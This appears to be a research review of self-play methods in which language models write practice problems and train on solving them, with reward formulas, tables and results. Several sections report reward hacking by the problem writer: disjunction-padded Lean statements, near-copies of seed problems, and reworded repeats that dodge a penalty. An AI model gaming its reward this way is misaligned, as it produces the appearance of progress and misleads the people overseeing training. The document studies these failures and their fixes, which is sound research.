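*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the writer a reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the student's solve rate, but gives nothing for a problem that the student never solves. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, which is highest when *s* is ½. The table applies both rules to eight attempts.

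| Attempts solved | Total size of the eight GRPO advantages | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the student learns nothing from a problem that it solves in none or all of its eight attempts. The total in the second column is proportional to the spread of the rewards, √(*s*(1 − *s*)), which is largest when *s* is one half, as Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Question Begets Question*.

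Absolute Zero's rule seems to favour problems that the student solves once in eight attempts, but many problems that hard get no success at all. If the student's true chance of success is *p*, the writer's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

which peaks at a *p* of about 0.26. The writer therefore does best with problems that the student solves about a quarter of the time.

Easier problems may be better starting points for writing new ones. Bao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write variants of competition problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Variants of problems that the student had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts helped more than variants of those it had solved in 1 to 7. But GPT-5-mini is an outside model that also supplied the answers, so the result may not carry over to a model that writes its own problems.

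### Checking answers with code or with votes

In Absolute Zero, one set of weights both writes and solves problems about short Python programs. The student must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The pipeline runs each new program twice and keeps it only if it works and gives the same output both times. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to supply it when writing the problem.

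The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks, although the training problems were all code. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for the 3B model and 13.2 for the 14B model.

Other exact checkers can replace Python. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model to write and solve planning problems, and use optimization software to compute the answers. They reward the model for writing problems whose constraints interact, which worked better in their tests than a reward based on the solve rate.

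In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues train two copies of one base model separately, one to write maths questions and the other to answer them. The questions are in ordinary language and can't simply be run as code, so majority votes supply the pseudo-labels. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score by about 6.5 points.

The votes also affect the writer's reward, because *s* in R-Zero is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A confusing question that splits the student's answers in half earns the same reward as a sound but difficult one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends R-Zero to images, finds that this reward does not reliably identify problems that will teach a student to use tools. For tasks with no checkable answer, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the writer and the student.

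*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that demonstrated self-improvement was strongest when formal checkers assessed the model's work and weakest when the model assessed its own.

### How writers exploit the reward

Even with a perfect checker, a solve rate doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier studies, and found that the model learned to exploit this when writing problems.

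The goal was to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a program check every proof. The writer and the student both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B but had separate weights. In each round, the student tried every theorem eight times. For each theorem the student had not yet proved, the writer produced one simpler, related problem, which the student also tried eight times. The writer's reward was one minus the student's solve rate on that problem, or zero if the student never solved it or if it was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

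Over time, the writer began to produce long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems took this form, compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The student could solve enough of these problems to earn the writer its reward, but they helped the student less with the theorems it was supposed to prove.

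The remedy was a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide rates each problem for clarity and for relevance to the unproved theorem, and the pipeline multiplies the writer's reward by this rating. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as long and as simple in form as the original theorems. The Guide relied on some outside input. Bailey and colleagues improved its instructions by checking the generated problems for flaws, and they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to fix its output format.

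The researchers extrapolated the learning curves and estimate that the student would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. Giving the writer the unproved theorems mattered more. A writer given neither the theorems nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, while the full method's estimated limit was 7% higher.

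After 6.3 million generations, or about 1,900 per theorem, the 7B student had proved more of the theorems than the 671B version of the model did with four attempts per theorem. The smaller model therefore had far more opportunities to succeed.

### When the writer copies its prompt

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the writer for problems that should help the student with a chosen set of reference problems. Let *g* be the gradient of the student's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the gradient on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about

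$$\eta\; g \cdot g_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The writer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. This doesn't depend on their lengths, so the writer can't increase its reward just by producing problems with large gradients.

One version of Absolute Zero used 32 maths problems with solutions as references, which the problem writer never saw. The new reward beat Absolute Zero's own by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths, averaged over three seeds. The maths result is uncertain because scores varied by almost three points between seeds.

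Most of Absolute Zero's improvement came from practice on checked problems, and little or none from rewarding the model for the difficulty of the problems it wrote. In a control run, the model still wrote problems and trained on solving them, but earned no reward for writing them. It scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on maths, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the reward, and 46.6% and 40.5% before training.

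The Lean version had no outside references. The writer saw a seed, a theorem that the student had already proved, and the seed's proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match that gradient was to repeat the seed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, and many differed from their seed only in variable names. As with leaked reference solutions, content from the teacher's prompt entered the training signal. Copying would rarely have helped in Bailey and colleagues' setup, where the writer saw only theorems that the student had failed to prove.

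To discourage the writer from copying the seed, *CompassPlay* multiplied its reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the share of distinct tokens across the problem and the seed that appear in both. If 9 out of 12 appear in both, the writer keeps only a quarter of its reward. Copying then fell below 0.5%. The student matched the final result of a difficulty-based reward with 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 iterations, however, it had proved only slightly more theorems (2,031 compared with 2,010), and each method had only one run.

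### Writing problems for a single question

A model can also write practice problems to prepare for one specific question. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B does this for competitive programming, without testing its answers to the target question. The main weights stay frozen, and the model trains one small LoRA correction as the problem writer and another as the student. When both roles shared one correction, their updates conflicted.

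The writer sees the target question and some of its own earlier problems, with the student's solve rate on each. It drafts a problem and a program that solves it, then rewrites the problem statement to match the program and adds test inputs. Running the program on these inputs gives the expected outputs. The writer gets the same triangular reward as in R-Zero, but the solve rate is based on these tests instead of votes.

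One target question is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers from the list that includes it. The first practice problem is to find the largest integer that divides at least *K* numbers in the list. A later one is to find each number's largest divisor that also divides at least *K* numbers in the list. This restates the target question more simply, so the writer had already found the key idea.

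The method raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points on questions that Qwen3-8B originally solved in more than 0% but less than 70% of 512 attempts. Most of the gain came within ten training steps. The method brought almost no gain on questions the model originally solved in at most 10% of attempts, probably because the writer couldn't find the steps that lead to a solution.

Majority voting did slightly better than Yoshiyama and colleagues' method when the correct solution was the most common one, but much worse when it was only the second most common. A user who can't check answers wouldn't know which case applies. Each new question also needs its own training run.

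### How much compute goes into writing?

Measuring a problem's difficulty takes more generation than writing the problem. Bailey and colleagues' student attempted each new problem eight times. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one Qwen3-4B-Base model wrote 128 candidate problems per step. Measuring their difficulty took up to 1,024 attempts, while the student trained on only 128.

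CompassPlay's timings for Absolute Zero show a similar pattern. An average step took 163 seconds, of which 72 were spent estimating solve rates and computing the writer's reward, and 14 updating the weights. The other 77 included both writing problems and generating the student's training answers, so there is no separate figure for writing.

Comparing gradients raised the time per step to 222 seconds. A full run took 95 GPU-hours, while a run with Absolute Zero's reward took 71. When both had used about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on maths.

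### Why the problems become narrower

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. They attribute this to repetition that R-Zero doesn't penalize. Its penalty applies to questions that share wording with others in the same batch, so the model writing the questions can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier rounds, or by changing only the story in a problem, for example from chickens and rabbits to cars and wheels. As training went on, the penalty fell while both kinds of repetition increased.

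Li and colleagues store earlier questions. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program, and the question writer loses reward if the program resembles earlier ones, so a question about rabbits and one about wheels count as the same if they need the same calculation. The student also practises on some old questions. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average maths score rose from 42.6% to 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero.

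The writer can also run out of useful problems. When Bailey and colleagues froze the writer, the student soon mastered the kinds of problems the writer produced. With a training method that made the student's answers to a given problem nearly identical, almost every problem had a solve rate of 0 or 1, so the writer received no reward to learn from. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, fewer than 1% of new problems were still usable late in training, and progress stopped. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, reports that students peaked within about 50 steps and results after the second round depended on the model's size.

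### Which problems should enter training?

Pu and colleagues argue that a training loop's stability depends more on which problems it admits than on how it rewards the answers. They had Qwen3-4B-Base predict the output of programs it had written. A strict filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The student earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other rollouts. They repeated the experiment in a small arithmetic language where every valid expression has exactly one answer. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Accuracy started at about 14 for Python and 53 for the small language.

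| Filter | Writer's reward based on | Student's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| Strict | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| Strict | Writer's own answer | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| None | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| None | Writer's own answer | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| None | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
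| None | Writer's own answer | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

Without the filter, the Python writer produced programs whose output could change from one run to the next, and even rewarding the true output didn't prevent collapse. In the small language, rewarding the true output kept the student near its starting level, while rewarding agreement led to collapse. So the reward matters, but it can only help if the problems have definite answers.

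A strict filter was enough to keep the agreement reward stable in Pu and colleagues' work, but it may not be enough elsewhere. Shafayat and colleagues' maths problems also had definite answers, and their student still collapsed when it trained on its own votes. Pu and colleagues' task was narrower, and a penalty kept their student close to its original predictions.

They also tested a filter that let some invalid programs through, with rewards based on the model's own answers and agreement. When 5% of the invalid programs got through, the gap between the student's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.4% to 66.8%. When 40% got through, test accuracy fell to 0.4%, but an average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level.

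In another run, the filter was strict for the first 150 steps and then let through 5%. Test accuracy ended at 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a filter that stayed strict. The leak did more harm when it started later, which is odd, so differences between single runs may explain part of the result. The gap between reward and true accuracy is the earliest sign of trouble, but measuring it requires some problems with known answers.
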